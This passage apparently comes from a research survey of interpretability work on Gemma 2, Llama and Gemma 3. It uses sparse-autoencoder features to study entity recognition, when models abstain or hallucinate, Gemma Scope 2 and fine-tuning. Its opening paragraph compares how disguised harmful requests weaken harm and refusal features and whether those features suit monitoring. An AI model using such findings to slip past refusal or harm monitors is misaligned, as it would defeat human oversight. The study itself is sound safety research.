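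Gemma 2 and Llama differ more on disguised requests. When a disguise got Gemma 2 to comply, its harm features were 49% weaker than on an explicit version of the request. In Llama, the harm features were only 10% weaker, although the refusal features were 40% weaker. Llama's harm features might therefore be more useful for monitoring than Gemma 2's, because they stay strong even when the model complies.

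Different model families may also reach similar replies through different concepts. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) traced replies to messages about suicidal thoughts. It traced Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B directly, and used Qwen3-1.7B as a stand-in for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Features for hedging and disclaimers appeared in Gemma's graphs for five of six replies, while Llama's graphs centred on forum formatting, personal disclosure and apology. But only 19% of the Gemma features and 14% of the Llama features occurred in more than one reply by the same model, so some of the difference between the models may come from the particular replies.

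These comparisons match results, so they don't establish that two models have the same feature. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) provide a way to test this in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They fit a map from one model's residual stream x to another's, y ≈ Ax + b, which turns a direction d into Ad. They found that small and large models represent text very similarly, although features for meaning and for structure transferred differently. Mapping the 2B model's "unknown" direction into the 9B model and comparing it with the 9B model's own "unknown" feature would show whether both sizes use the same signal.

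### Does Gemma 2 decline by default?

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) proposes that features for being unable to answer are active by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for the assistant's role activate them, and features for names in general activate features for unknown names. Familiar entities and questions with known answers suppress both. On this account, the model hallucinates when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model can't recall the fact.

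Parts of this fit Gemma 2. Its known feature is two layers before its unknown feature, so the known feature could suppress the unknown one. Removing the unknown direction reduces refusals in both Gemma 2 and Llama. Steering with the known feature made Gemma 2 invent facts about Wilson Brown.

The new songs fit less well. If every name counts as unknown until the known feature fires, each title should activate one feature or the other. In the 2B model, the share of titles that activated neither was at least

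100% − 53% − 6% = 41%

The corresponding minimum is 23% in the 9B model and about 11% in Llama, so Llama is closer to the pattern the Claude account predicts. But more specific features could be active on the missing titles, as happens in feature absorption.

Gemma 2's behaviour also fits poorly with the idea that it declines by default. The 2B chat model declines only about a third of questions about unfamiliar entities, and it tends to answer "Yes" when asked whether it knows them. If it does have such a default, something overrides it very easily.

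It is difficult to check the role of the assistant's turn with Gemma Scope, because most of its dictionaries were trained on base models and plain documents. The mechanism proposed for Gemma 2 changes attention, which Anthropic's graphs leave out, so the same model could have both this mechanism and the one in those graphs. Researchers could start testing this by raising Gemma 2's "known" feature on unfamiliar names and checking whether the "unknown" feature falls two layers later.

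A study of ten other chat models suggests nearly the reverse of Claude's default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured

margin = highest score of a word that begins an answer − highest score of a word that begins an abstention

They then identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that shift this margin. In models including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B and 12B, components that favour answering act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the outcome. The margin favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions on average, and on 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

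Gemma 2's frequent guesses look more like this pattern than like Claude's. But Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer or with missing evidence, which may not engage the same mechanism as an unfamiliar name. A model could also lean towards answering in its early layers and still decline whenever nothing supports an answer, so the order of the layers doesn't show whether answering or declining is the default.

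### Gemma Scope 2 and tests on Gemma 3

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), announced on 19 December, extends the dictionaries to all of Gemma 3. It removes several of the limits that affected work on Gemma 2:

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of the 27B | Every layer of Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Dictionaries for chat models | Three layers of the 9B | Every layer of every size |
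| Single-layer transcoders | 2B base | Every layer of every base and chat model |
| Cross-layer transcoders | None | 270M and 1B |
| Widths available at every layer | 16k, and 65k or 131k | 16k and 262k |
| Training against absorption | None | A version of the Matryoshka loss |

The Matryoshka loss trains nested dictionaries, in which the first features must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. A small inner dictionary might have room for a "starts with S" feature but not a "short" feature, so the general feature must also fire on the word "short". Google DeepMind says this reduces absorption, but any particular feature may still have an unknown number of gaps.

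Most tests on Gemma 3 so far address related questions instead of repeating a Gemma 2 experiment. Wong and colleagues steered the 1B and 4B models with language-specific features, which supports the Gemma 2 findings on language. The candidate reasoning features failed strict tests on both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The HalluSAE method beat random features by much less on Gemma 3 than on Gemma 2 9B, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for the Gemma 3 test, so the change of task could explain the difference.

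*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to compare the Gemma 3 1B chat model before and after further training on four separate tasks. After training on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the layer 22 activations had a cosine similarity of 0.960 to the originals, but the similarity between the feature strengths was only 0.557. This resembles the finding that chat training changes when Gemma 2's features fire. However, Chopra started from a chat model, so the result provides little evidence about what changes when a base model is trained into a chat model.

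The contrast between the two similarities is also less surprising than it looks. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.96, the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one has

√(1 − 0.96²) = 28%

of its length, which could push many features across their thresholds.

No one appears to have directly repeated the entity and harm-to-refusal experiments with Gemma Scope 2 yet. Its new chat dictionaries would suit both, because researchers could read features at the turn markers without relying on a base model's dictionary. A different result could come from either the new model or the new way of training dictionaries. Running a linear probe and a difference of averages on both generations of Gemma would help separate these causes, since neither method depends on a dictionary.
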